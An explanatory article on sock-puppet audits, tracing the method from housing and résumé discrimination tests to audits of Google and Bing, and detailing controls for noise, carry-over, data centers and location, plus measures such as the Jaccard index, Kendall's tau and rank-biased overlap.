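# Sock-puppet audits of search engines and whether the method can audit deployed chatbots

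## What is a sock-puppet audit?

A sock-puppet audit tests, from the outside, whether an online service treats different users differently. Researchers set up accounts or browser sessions, called sock puppets, that appear to be ordinary users. The researchers make the sock puppets differ in one respect, have them all make the same request, and compare the results. The method developed in studies of search engines, and researchers have since applied it to video recommendations and to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

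In a typical audit, run in 2012 and 2013, a team based mainly at Northeastern University tested whether Google and Bing use the gender in a person's profile to choose search results. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team created four new accounts, with one profile set to "male", two to "female" and one to "other". A script logged in to each account and sent the same 120 queries from all of them at the same moment, every day for 30 days. The team compared the result pages and found no effect of gender on either search engine.

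Result pages can differ for reasons unrelated to the user, so the team included a second "female" account as a control twin, a puppet set up identically to the first. Any difference between the two is noise, and the amount of difference between such identical puppets is the noise floor. If the "male" account's results had differed from the "female" account's by more than the noise floor, the team would have had evidence that gender mattered.

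### From landlords to algorithms

The design comes from research on housing discrimination. Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, trace it to community audits of the 1950s. In these audits, a White tester and a minority tester with matching incomes and housing needs asked the same landlord or agent about the same kind of home, and each separately recorded how the visit went. In 1977 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development used the method nationally, with 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas, and found widespread discrimination against African-American homeseekers.

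Chance affected the results of these studies too. Another customer might rent the apartment between the two visits, or an agent in a hurry might show the later visitor fewer units. Researchers therefore disagreed about how to measure discrimination. Suppose agents favor the White tester in 30% of tests and the minority tester in 20%. The "gross" measure of discrimination is 30%. The "net" measure subtracts the second figure from the first to give 10%, which is right if the 20% is pure chance and too low if some agents prefer minority customers. To check this directly, the department's national study of 2000 sent a third tester in two metropolitan areas. Two of the three testers were of the same race, so race could not explain any difference in how agents treated those two. According to Turner and James, the check suggested that most, if not all, of the treatment favoring minority testers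 was random. The second "female" account on Google provides the same kind of check.

Another weakness of human testers is that no two people match in everything except race. Testers also know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally influence the interview. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, avoided both problems by sending invented résumés instead of people. They sent nearly 5,000 in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and randomly gave each résumé a White-sounding or African-American-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names received about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with one for every 15 for the others. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in skill or experience cannot explain the gap. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large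 U.S. Employers*, later used the same method with more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the effect varied substantially between companies.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. It noted that a housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among thousands of landlords, none of whom matters much individually, whereas an audit of Google tests Google itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan could average over more than a thousand employers, but a search auditor has only one search engine and must repeat the test across many queries, days and accounts.

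### Five kinds of audit

Sandvig and colleagues set out five audit designs. In a *code audit*, researchers read the algorithm itself. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, listed the airline's own flights ahead of shorter and cheaper ones, and in 1984 US regulators set a precedent by ordering such systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked. Disclosure can show the rules a company wrote, but it reveals much less about what the system does, which also depends on its input data. After Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did.

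A *noninvasive user audit* collects information from real users about their normal activity, through surveys or logs they agree to share. This captures ordinary use without disturbing the platform. But nothing is randomly assigned, so if poorer users get worse results, the difference could have many causes. The sample also has to include enough people from each group, and they have to be willing to talk about their race, income or health. Users may also misremember what they saw, although saved pages or browser plug-ins reduce this problem.

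In a *scraping audit*, a program sends a platform repeated requests without pretending to be a user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* did this to Netflix and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Scraping can catalogue what a service will give out, but it doesn't compare users, so it cannot show that a user's characteristics caused anything. Sandvig and colleagues also count access through an API, the programming interface that lets software query a system directly, as scraping. Much of the published testing of language models works this way, so its questions do not reach the company the way a customer's do, even when they sound human.

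In a *sock-puppet audit*, researchers create fake users, assign them the feature being tested, and hold the rest fixed. This allows the same controlled comparison as the résumé experiment, but in software. Researchers can also study attributes that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. The method requires deception, and a large number of fake users may disturb the system under study. The results can show that a service reacts to a feature, but they are weak evidence of how often real people encounter that reaction, because the users and their histories are invented.

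A *crowdsourced audit* replaces the script with hired or volunteer humans who follow the researchers' instructions. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising of the five, largely because having a person use a website carries less legal risk than having a program do the same thing. A field study is a similar method in which real users ask the service set questions from their own accounts. Hannák and colleagues ran one alongside their puppets, with 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. Participants have years of genuine history, which new puppets lack, but the researchers do not know what is in that history and so cannot easily tell which part of it changed the results.

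The 2014 paper was pessimistic about sock puppets. A Supreme Court ruling supported housing testers, but software testers faced the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorized computer access. Sandvig and colleagues read the law as letting a website's operator define what counted as authorized, and they doubted that the design would be workable in very many important situations. Their forecast was too pessimistic. Hannák and colleagues had already run their experiments by then and, as far as they could tell, none of their accounts were banned or flagged. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), itself a sock-puppet audit, cites several others. Legal concerns remain, though. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) warns that platforms' terms of service may restrict automated browsing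 even for research.

### The causal question

A sock-puppet audit estimates how the output would change if one feature of the user changed and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe this directly, because the same person cannot send the same query at the same moment as both a man and a woman. The auditor instead compares the outputs for two puppets that differ in that feature, and the comparison is less reliable if the puppets also differ in other ways.

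Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot gives different investment advice to older people. One puppet gives its age as 30 and asks on Monday from Boston, while another gives its age as 65 and asks on Thursday from Miami. If their answers differ, the cause could be age, city, or an update the company installed on Wednesday. City and date are confounds, meaning that they vary along with the feature being tested and could explain the difference in output. The auditor therefore repeats the test with both puppets asking from Boston at the same minute. The stated age of 65 is the treatment, and the puppet aged 30 is the control. A second puppet aged 30 serves as the control twin. If the two 30-year-olds' answers differ from each other as much as they differ from the 65-year-old's, the auditor has no evidence that age affects the advice.

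Careful timing does not remove every confound, because some are part of the treatment itself. An auditor changes only a signal of a user's race or age, not the trait itself. A signal is an attribute that the service can see or infer, such as a name, a declared age or an IP address (the number that identifies a connection on the internet). One signal can suggest several traits. For example, an employer who reads "Lakisha" may infer something about social class as well as race. To check for this, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to find the education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found little relationship between the mothers' education and the callback rates.

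The person or service being audited may also fail to detect the attribute a tester is meant to signal. For the 2012 housing study, coders read testers' names and listened to recordings of their speech to judge whether an agent on the telephone could have identified their race. When any audit finds no difference in treatment, the service may have ignored the attribute or never detected it.

### What produces a search page, and what produces a chatbot's answer

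Google's guide to its search engine describes three stages, which are crawling, indexing and serving. Programs fetch pages from the web, and other programs analyze them and store the results in an index. When a user enters a query, the engine matches it against the index and ranks the results, using factors such as the user's location and device. New pages enter the index all the time. Many data centers hold copies of the index, and Hannák and colleagues found that different centers could return different results for the same query. Search companies also run A/B tests, in which they show some users altered results and measure whether those users click more.

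Earlier activity can also affect what a search engine shows. Google's *How Search works with your activity* gives the example of someone who searches for chocolate cake and then types "how to make", and is then more likely to see the suggestion "how to make chocolate frosting". The influence of an earlier query or conversation on a later answer is called the carry-over effect. If two puppets have different histories, a difference in their results may come from those histories rather than from the characteristic being tested.

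A chatbot product is built around a language model, which takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because this picking, called sampling, is random, the same question can produce different answers even when nothing else has changed.

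Several other layers surround the model, and Wang and colleagues list them in the order in which they can affect a request. Early on, the account's subscription tier or an A/B test may determine how the company routes the request. The product then places a system prompt, a set of company instructions that the user normally does not see, before the user's words. It may also add the user's own standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, and memory, which is information kept from past conversations. The system may run a web search while composing an answer, in which case anything that makes search results unstable can also affect the answer. Filters and formatting may alter the text before it appears on the screen.

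The chat interface is the website or app with all these layers. A request through the API skips many of them. It includes no system prompt or tools unless the developer adds them, and the developer can set some sampling options. Wang and colleagues found that the two routes give measurably different results. Ordinary users mostly use the chat interface.

Sampling also changes the causal question. A chatbot has a range of possible answers to a question, some more likely than others, and each run draws one of them. The auditor therefore has to ask whether the distribution of answers differs between one kind of user and another, and a single pair of answers can hardly settle that. Test-retest agreement is how often two runs of the same question under the same conditions get the same score, and it is one way to describe how much the answers to that question vary. Agreement depends on how answers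 are scored. If they are scored only as right or wrong, two answers in completely different words agree as long as both are right. An auditor who cares about tone or about what an answer leaves out needs a different score, and may find less agreement.

### Noise, place and person

The claim that a service gives different answers to different users can mean any of three things. *Random variation* is the difference that would appear even if the same user asked twice. On a search engine, it comes from A/B tests, mismatched data centers and a constantly changing index. Google has told users that searches a few minutes apart may return different results because new content has appeared. On a chatbot, sampling adds further variation to every answer.

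*Localization* is a change in the answer based on where the query appears to come from. Someone in Toronto who asks about tenants' rights should get a different answer from someone in Texas, even if the service has no information about either of them beyond the connection. Auditors call this apparent network location the query's vantage point, and they can change it by routing the traffic through a machine elsewhere.

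*Personalization* is a change in a service's output caused by what the service knows or infers about the user. For example, if the service has stored the user's remark that they are vegetarian, the remark affects its answer to every recipe request.

Whether localized results count as personalized is partly a matter of convention. Google's help pages list localization as a separate reason that results vary. Hannák and colleagues counted location as one of the user features that a search engine can personalize on, and they found measurable effects only for location and for whether the user was logged in. Readers who see a figure for the share of search results that are "personalized" therefore need to check whether it includes shop branches and local news. If two puppets with different profiles also connect from different cities, an auditor can mistake a local result for an effect of the profile.

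## How do search audits separate personalization from noise?

The results that Hannák and colleagues collected in 2012 and 2013 are out of date because Google and Bing have changed a great deal since then. Their method has lasted better, and later auditors of search engines and online shops copied its controls, sometimes matching their timing to the minute.

### One feature at a time

Each experiment tested a single feature, such as age or browser, with one account for each possible value and a control account identical to one of them. The default profile was a 27-year-old woman using Chrome 22 on Windows 7. The 2013 version by Hannák and colleagues covered only Google and ran each experiment for seven days. The 2017 version extended the runs to 30 days and added Bing and DuckDuckGo, a search engine whose operator promises not to track users or personalize results.

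Most of the 120 queries came from Google's list of the most popular searches of 2011, and ten health queries came from the medical site WebMD. The team left out "navigational" queries, which are searches for one particular website, because they tend to have a single correct answer. They chose popular queries because these affect many people, and they covered 12 categories because nobody outside the companies knew which topics the engines personalized. Even so, Hannák and colleagues accepted that the method can find personalization but can't rule it out, since another query or feature might have triggered it.

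A script ran the searches through PhantomJS, a web browser with no visible window. It used the ordinary search page because search engines' APIs sometimes return different results. The script saved the first page of results, usually about ten, and the team compared the main link of each result. A box of news stories or pictures counted as one result.

### Keeping the search engine constant

The first control was to have all the accounts search at the same moment, so that changes to the index during the experiment affected them all together.

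The second control dealt with differences between data centers. These persist today, since Google tells users that improvements to its ranking take time to reach every center. A browser normally finds a search engine by looking up its name in a directory called DNS, which may send two browsers to different centers. Hannák and colleagues bypassed the lookup by writing one fixed server address into a file on their computer. Hoang et al. (2015), in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, reused this control but wrote only that they "expected" all their searches to reach a single server. An outsider who fixes the address still cannot see how many machines answer behind it.

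The third control held location constant, since search engines infer it from the IP address. The team gave each account its own address but took all the addresses from one "/24 subnet", a block of 256 addresses that share the first three of their four numbers, so that Google would infer the same location for every account. The team relaxed this rule only when testing the effect of location.

### The carry-over experiment

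The carry-over effect, in which one search changes the results of the next, needed a separate control. Hannák and colleagues searched Google from a Boston address for "hawaii" and immediately afterward for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The second results page listed the Boston store, as expected, but also a question-and-answer page about whether the chain had a store in Hawaii.

To find out how long this effect lasted, the team entered a query in one browser, waited, and entered a second. In a separate browser they entered only the second query. They varied the wait and repeated the experiment 50 times with different pairs of queries. For "test" followed by "touring", the two browsers' pages shared about seven of ten results when the wait was shorter than ten minutes. Google had apparently combined the two words, since some of the results concerned the Turing test. After ten minutes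 the effect disappeared. Other pairs behaved similarly, and the effect occurred both with and without a Google account. Bing and DuckDuckGo showed no carry-over.

The team therefore waited 11 minutes between queries, and did so on all three engines for consistency. At that rate, 120 queries take 22 hours, so an account could complete only one run a day.

Some auditors have argued that they can skip waiting between searches if every account sends the same queries in the same order, because carry-over then changes all of their pages equally. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) left carry-over uncontrolled for this reason. The argument works for comparisons between accounts, as long as the service relies on recent searches to the same degree for every user, but it fails for descriptions of a single page. An auditor who reports what shoppers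 see when they search for one product is reporting what they see just after searching for another.

Other auditors have adopted the wait without checking whether it fits the service. *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces* (2020), an audit of Amazon, used the 11 minutes measured on Google as its benchmark and waited 20 minutes to be safe. Twenty minutes may well be enough, but a measurement of Google in 2012 is weak evidence about Amazon in 2020. An auditor can repeat the two-browser experiment on any service with little effort.

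Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm*, repeated a version of the carry-over test. On a computer in Cambridge, England, they searched for "best pizza places". Ten minutes later they searched for "Train tickets to Manchester" and then for the pizza places again, and a result about Manchester appeared in the middle of the page. After another ten minutes it was gone. The test was small, with only one further query to confirm it, but it suggests that carry-over still existed on Google's main results page after more than a decade, with much the same time limit. They found no such effect in Google's News tab, the page they wanted to study.

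They made the Manchester search in a normal browser window, but the Manchester result also appeared in an incognito window. The two kinds of window do not share cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognize it, so Google must have linked the searches some other way, perhaps through the IP address. Using a clean browser instead of waiting may therefore not prevent carry-over.

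Many recent audits nevertheless rely on clean browsers. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes software that wipes the browser after every query and starts a new query every seven minutes, although carry-over can last ten minutes. Later versions add a second safeguard by moving each puppet to a different search engine after every query. With six engines, a puppet returns to Google only after 42 minutes.

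Google also acknowledges carry-over between searches, listing "current searches" among the information it still uses after a user turns personalization off. Signed-in users can now click a link on some result pages to see the same results without personalization, but this is an imperfect control because the second page loads later than the first and, by Google's account, still reflects location, language, device and current searches.

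### What the control twin adds

Outside auditors cannot turn off a search engine's A/B tests, but they can measure the tests' effect with a control twin. *Personalization in Online Services* (Hannak, 2016), a doctoral thesis that includes the search study, gives the example of a shopping site that might charge Firefox and Safari users different prices. One search from each browser is not enough, because an A/B test may have put the two searches into different groups by chance. The auditor therefore adds a second Firefox puppet as the twin.

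If the two Firefox puppets disagree on 6 of every 100 results, while Firefox and Safari disagree on 15, then about 9 in every 100 results differ because of the browser. The auditor cannot tell which 9, because any of the 15 differences could have occurred anyway. Hannak therefore reports only the overall rate and never calls an individual difference personalization.

Popular anecdotes about two people getting different results for the same search can't separate personalization from noise. Eli Pariser, who popularized the term "filter bubble", described two people who searched Google for "BP". One got investment news about the company, and the other got information about its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Neither person had a twin, an identical user running the same search, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from who they were.

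The twin also depends on how personalization is defined. Hannak counts a difference as personalization only if it results from something attached to the user's request, such as a cookie, browser type or IP address. Under this definition, an A/B test is noise if the company assigns users to groups at random, but personalization if it assigns them by location or browser.

### Which results, and in what order

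The auditor needs a measure of similarity to compare a page with its twin. Hannák and colleagues used two, one for which results appeared and one for their order.

The Jaccard index measures overlap. It is the number of results that appear on both pages, divided by the number that appear on at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If two pages of ten results share k of them, they contain 20 − k distinct results in total, so their Jaccard index is J = k/(20 − k). Ten shared results give 1, nine give 9/11 or 0.82, and the seven in the carry-over experiment give 7/13 or 0.54. Averages are easy to misread because replacing one of ten shared results lowers J by 0.18. Hannák and colleagues describe an average of 0.91 in their location tests as a difference of generally one result. If no page differed by more than one result, that average would mean that half the pages had one replaced result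 and the other half had none.

Kendall's tau measures order. The auditor takes every possible pair of results and checks whether both pages rank the two in the same order. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are n results, then:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Ten results form 45 pairs. If two adjacent results swap places, 44 pairs keep their order and one reverses, so tau is (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1. The formula works only for results that appear on both pages, so the auditor needs a rule for the rest, such as leaving them out.

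In 2013, Hannák and colleagues measured order by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps needed to turn one list into the other. The 2017 article uses Kendall's tau instead, but it reports an average tau of 2.12 for the location tests on Google, and tau cannot exceed 1. The number is left over from the 2013 paper, which correctly reports it as an edit distance.

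Neither the Jaccard index nor tau takes account of where on the page a change occurs, though users pay most attention to the top. Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, an audit of searches about the Israel-Palestine conflict, used a measure called rank-biased overlap (RBO). It computes the share of common results in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages these shares with weights that shrink down the page:

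RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ × (results shared in the top d) / d

The sum runs over every depth d. A smaller p gives more weight to the top results. Damião and colleagues set p to 0.7, which gives the first ten results 99% of the weight.

The following table shows how the three measures respond to the same changes. The tau column covers only results that appear on both pages, and the RBO column assumes that the two lists otherwise continue identically below rank 10.

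| Change to a page of ten results | Jaccard | Kendall's tau | RBO (p = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2 trade places | 1 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Ranks 9 and 10 trade places | 1 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| The last result moves to the top | 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| A new result replaces the last one | 0.82 | 1 | 0.997 |
| A new result replaces the first one | 0.82 | 1 | 0.48 |

RBO suits an auditor who wants a single number that reflects what users notice, but a low score could mean either that a new result appeared at the top or that the old results changed order. Hannak rejected single-number measures for this reason and measured overlap and order separately.

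### A noise floor in numbers

A small pilot by Hannák and colleagues shows why it helps to have both measures. For their field study, the team needed to route real users' searches through their own computer. Google refused encrypted searches that arrived this way, so participants had to use the unencrypted site, while the control accounts used the encrypted one. To measure the size of this confound, the team ran the 120 queries every day for a week in three automated Firefox browsers, two using the encrypted site and one using the unencrypted site.

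| Pages compared | Average Jaccard | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted and encrypted (noise floor) | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| Encrypted and unencrypted | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The two encrypted browsers were set up identically, and they returned almost the same results. Over the week they produced 840 pairs of pages, and their average overlap of 0.998 corresponds to about nine replaced results in total. The order of the results was much less stable. A tau of 0.88 means that two or three of the 45 pairs of results on a typical page had switched order.

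Noise can reorder results without changing the overlap between two pages, because a result leaves the page only if it falls below rank 10. If a box of news stories drops three places but stays on the page, for example, three pairs of results switch order and the Jaccard index stays at 1. Google tells users that personalization, too, sometimes changes only the order of results, and an auditor who measured only overlap would miss this.

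Hannák and colleagues concluded from the pilot that noise caused more variation than encryption did. This is true of the order of results, where noise lowered tau by 0.12 and encryption lowered it by a further 0.09. But noise lowered the overlap index by only 0.002, and encryption lowered it by another 0.048, about 24 times as much. Encryption's effect on overlap was small, equivalent to one replaced result on roughly every fourth page, but it was far above the noise floor.

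### Changes from one day to the next

Running queries simultaneously avoids much of the noise from results changing over time. When Hannák and colleagues compared each account's results with its own from the day before, the average Jaccard index was about 0.9 on both Google and Bing, and tau was about 0.5 on Google and 0.7 on Bing. On Google, roughly 11 of the 45 pairs therefore changed order overnight, compared with fewer than three between twins that searched at the same moment.

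Waiting a day changed which results Google returned about as much as moving to another US state. The average overlap between states, measured simultaneously, was 0.91. An auditor who tested one account on Monday and another on Tuesday would therefore see large differences regardless of the accounts' features.

Results changed at a steady rate over time, and the rate was the same for personalized and unpersonalized pages, but it varied by subject. Political queries had the most new results each day, and queries about gadgets also had more reordering than average, while factual "what is" queries changed little. Bad timing would therefore distort an audit of political searches more than an audit of medical definitions.

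Repeating an audit helps account for slower changes in search results. Damião and colleagues, studying a war while it was in the news, ran their audits at least twice over about five weeks. They also repeated one set of queries three times with puppets that had no browsing history, and found no trend over time.

### Noise that no control removes

Even with all these controls, twins still get different results. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* notes that some noise may come from sources unknown to auditors, and that the algorithm itself may add some. *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI* (2021) notes that search engines deliberately shuffle results to find the best order for a query. Comparing twins lets the auditor estimate the total noise, and the quality of the estimate depends on how the noise arises.

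If noise affects each search independently, a single twin is enough. Running 120 queries a day for 30 days gives 3,600 pairs of pages from an account and its twin, and chance differences average out. But some random differences stay with an account from one search to the next, and these don't average out. Hannak found that the travel site Expedia randomly assigned users to groups and showed some groups more expensive hotels. A user who cleared the browser's cookies was randomly assigned to a new group.

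Suppose a search engine randomly assigned each account to one of two equally likely buckets, which received different results, and kept it there for a month. An auditor tests one "male" account, one "female" account and a "female" twin. In a quarter of such audits, chance alone will put both "female" accounts in one bucket and the "male" account in the other. The auditor will then see no noise between the twins and a consistent difference between the genders, and 30 days of data will only make the mistake look more certain. Hannák and colleagues had some protection because their script cleared its cookies after each daily run, but that would not have helped if the engine had tied the buckets to the accounts.

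The remedy is to use more twin accounts. With five "male" and five "female" accounts, the chance that the buckets divide exactly along gender lines falls from one in four to one in 512. Later audits were designed with more twins. *Googling the Big Lie* (2024) used 40 identical puppets for each search engine in each location, all running at the same time. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) planned 80 copies of each of 14 invented people.

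An auditor with many puppets can also let conditions vary instead of controlling them. Hannák and colleagues tried to hold everything constant, including the server's address. This makes small effects easier to detect, but the finding then applies to one server and one block of addresses. Ulloa and colleagues instead spread identical puppets over many machines and IP addresses so that their results would include variation from sources they could not identify. This adds noise, so the auditor needs more puppets to detect an effect, but the finding is less likely to depend on one machine.

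Missing data can undo some of these gains. In one of Ulloa and colleagues' collections, from October 2020, 99% of the Firefox puppets returned ordinary Google results, but only 30% of the Chrome puppets did, partly because Google recognized the script more often in Chrome. An audit comparing the two browsers would have had good data for only one of them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* planned 1,120 accounts, but only 826 passed the verification checks at sign-up, and half of those were active for 12 days or fewer. If such losses are more common for one kind of user, comparing the remaining accounts is no longer fair.

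Finally, a service can change after the audit ends. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated two earlier sock-puppet studies of the video app. It ran its puppets in simultaneous pairs and included a scenario with no difference between the two, to measure noise. Some of the old procedures no longer worked well enough to run an audit, and the earlier findings had held only for a short time. Hannák and colleagues had expected the same of their own results and recommended repeating the measurements periodically. Doing so now would first require replacing their software, because it relied on PhantomJS, which is no longer developed.

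## How do search audits control for location?

Hannák and colleagues gave all their accounts neighboring IP addresses so that Google would infer the same location for each. Google has several other ways to learn where a user is, so matching IP addresses is not enough to control for location.

### How a search engine learns where a user is

Google estimates a searcher's location from several sources. A note at the bottom of the results page shows which source Google used. An auditor has to control each source separately.

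| Source of location | How an auditor can fix it | Google's note on the page |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | Send all searches from one block of addresses | "From your internet address" |
| Coordinates from the phone or computer | Give every puppet the same coordinates, or refuse permission | "From your device" |
| Home or work address saved in the account | Leave it blank | "Based on your places" |
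| Earlier searches | Use new accounts, clear cookies and wait between queries | "Based on your past activity" |

Controlling one source of location data does not control the others. If a user refuses to share coordinates, Google can still use the IP address, and the company says it will always estimate at least a general area. Routing a puppet's traffic through Miami changes its IP address but not a Boston home address saved in its account. Clearing cookies deletes the coordinates that Google may store in a browser for up to six hours, but not the areas that Google saves with a signed-in user's activity and keeps for 30 days. Earlier queries can also suggest a place the user has never visited. Someone who searches for coffee shops in Chelsea and then for a nail salon may see salons in Chelsea.

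Google may also use a page's language and the browser's time zone to estimate a user's country when it chooses ads. But its help pages list language separately from location as a reason that search results differ.

Giving all searches the same IP address does not always control for location. In the field study by Hannák and colleagues, all the participants' searches passed through the team's own computer, so Google saw a single IP address for everyone. Participants still received results for other places, especially when they searched for companies with many stores, presumably because Google knew their locations from their accounts. When the team examined the most personalized results by hand, they found that most of the differences on Google came from location.

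Withholding location altogether can also distort an audit. Slides from the antitrust trial against Google, published by the US Department of Justice (2023), quote a 2020 note about two comparisons of Google and Bing with very different results. In one, Bing had no user location, "so Google is much better", while in the other both engines had it. An auditor who compared the engines when only one had the user's location could wrongly conclude that the other was a worse search engine.

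### Ten states and nine "British" servers

Hannák and colleagues measured the effect of location by routing their accounts' searches through PlanetLab research computers in ten US states. Two accounts on each engine used the Massachusetts machine, so that one could serve as the other's control. Between states, the average Jaccard index was 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing, or roughly five replaced results in every ten pages on Google and seven on Bing. Both engines' pages differed clearly more between states than between the two Massachusetts accounts. DuckDuckGo returned essentially the same results everywhere.

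A search for "pier one", a chain of furniture stores, gave the California account a local news story about a store opening, while the Massachusetts account got a map and a city guide to stores near Boston. Most of the 120 queries had no local meaning, so the averages probably understate how much location affects results when people look for something nearby.

Each state also had only one machine, so the test could not separate the effect of a state from any peculiarity of that machine's IP address. The team had found such a peculiarity when it tried 22 servers rented from an Amazon data center in northern Virginia. Thirteen received normal results, but the other nine received pages with links ending in ".co.uk", as if the servers were in Britain. All nine had addresses in the same "/16 subnet", a block of 65,536 addresses that share the first two of their four numbers. Hannák and colleagues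 suspected an error in a database that matches IP addresses to places. They confirmed that the choice of Google account made no difference and stopped using Amazon's servers.

If the researchers had not noticed the location error, a page full of British links could have been mistaken for an effect of gender or age in another experiment. A puppet's effective location is the one the search engine assigns to it, so the auditor has to check it. Google now makes this easy by showing the location at the bottom of the results page.

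### Sending coordinates

*Location, Location, Location* (Kliman-Silver, Hannak and colleagues, 2015) compared search results for places as little as a mile apart, which is hard to do with IP addresses. The team used the mobile version of Google Search, which asks the browser for the device's coordinates. Their script intercepted the request and supplied coordinates they had chosen. The searches came from 44 machines in one small block of IP addresses, so the IP location stayed the same while the coordinates changed. The script also cleared its cookies after every query, which prevented Google from reusing the previous location.

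The team chose locations at three distances:

- 15 voting districts in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, on average a mile apart
- 22 counties in Ohio, on average 100 miles apart
- 22 US states

The study used 240 queries: 33 local terms (such as "bank" and "KFC"), 87 controversial topics and 120 politicians' names. It ran every search twice at the same time with the same coordinates, and repeated each query on five consecutive days at each distance.

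Before relying on the coordinates, the team checked whether Google used them rather than the IP address. Fifty PlanetLab machines across the United States sent the same coordinates and the same queries, and 94% of the results were identical. But the check used only controversial queries, and the main experiment showed that results for those hardly depend on location, so the machines would probably have received similar pages even if Google had ignored the coordinates. A check with local queries would have been stricter. Better evidence that the method worked is that Google printed the supplied location at the bottom of its pages, and that results for local queries changed when the team changed only the coordinates.

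Kliman-Silver and colleagues report that 18% to 34% of results for local queries varied with location, with more variation at greater distances. The largest increase was from districts a mile apart to counties 100 miles apart. The percentages appear to come directly from the Jaccard index. If so, even 34% means that only about one result in five was replaced.

Maps accounted for only 18% to 27% of the differences in results for local queries, and most of the changes were in ordinary links. Results for general terms such as "school" varied more than those for brand names. Results for controversial topics and politicians stayed so close to the noise floor that the team did not attribute the remaining differences to location. The exceptions among politicians were those with common names such as "Bill Johnson", which could refer to different people in different places.

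Local queries were also much noisier than the others. Two simultaneous searches from the same coordinates often got substantially different results, sometimes because one page had a map and the other did not. Kliman-Silver and colleagues found this puzzling, since Google had the exact coordinates. The noise was about the same at all three distances but varied greatly between queries. An auditor who measured it on political searches and applied that figure to restaurant searches would set the noise floor far too low and mistake noise for localization.

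The team also asked whether Google treats neighborhoods differently depending on who lives in them. It compared 25 characteristics of the voting districts, including income and ethnic composition, and none explained why some districts received similar pages. The team concluded that Google does not appear to use demographics for localization, but 15 districts in one county are weak evidence for that.

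Location may change the links in search results without changing what an auditor is trying to measure. *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines* (Vincent, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) adapted the coordinate method to desktop searches to study how often Google shows Wikipedia. Pages from different places had an average Jaccard index of 0.86, where 1 means complete overlap. Yet the share of pages with a Wikipedia link typically differed by only one percentage point between urban and rural counties, rich and poor counties, or counties with opposite voting patterns.

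Vincent and colleagues searched from one location after another, citing Kliman-Silver and colleagues' finding that the size of the localization effect was consistent over time. The results themselves can still change from hour to hour, so the 0.86 may reflect differences in time as well as place.

### How one audit found inconsistency in 98% of searches

The early audits of Google seem at first to contradict each other. Hannák and colleagues found that a result was 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ between a real user and a control account than between two control accounts. *Exposing Inconsistent Web Search Results with Bobble* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2014) reported some inconsistency in 98% of searches.

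Bobble was a Chrome extension that passed its users' Google searches to a server, and machines elsewhere in the world repeated them without logging in or sending old cookies. The team had more than 300 of these machines and analyzed 76,307 queries from 2012. It called a query inconsistent if the machines received more than one version of the results, so a single different link on a single machine was enough. Hannák and colleagues instead counted differences result by result. If one machine in 300 received one different link in every search, 100% of queries would be inconsistent by Bobble's measure, but the average difference counted result by result would be close to zero.

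Counting a search term as different when even one machine's results differ also magnifies noise. When one machine searched twice in a row, about 1% of search terms gave inconsistent results. Suppose each machine independently had a 1% chance of receiving a different page through noise alone. The chance that at least one of n machines would receive a different page is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 39% for 50 machines and 95% for 300.

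Xing and colleagues tested one source of noise, differences between data centers, by sending 23,362 queries both to Google's normal address and to one fixed IP address. The fixed address produced fewer versions of each page, but about 98% of the queries were still inconsistent, so data centers were not the main cause of the inconsistency. The remaining noise could still have contributed, because about 0.8% of terms gave inconsistent results even when one machine searched the same address twice.

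The comparison of pairs of machines is better evidence that location mattered. Search results from two machines within 50 kilometers of each other matched about as often as results from one machine searching twice, and results from machines farther apart matched less often. Beyond 50 kilometers, greater distance made no clear difference.

Xing and colleagues also compared each user's own page with the page from the nearest machine, to measure the effect of the user's profile. They found that 28.6% of results differed, more than twice the figure from Hannák and colleagues. Xing and colleagues suggested that the gap arose because their users typed their own queries, which are more likely to relate to past searches than queries from a fixed list.

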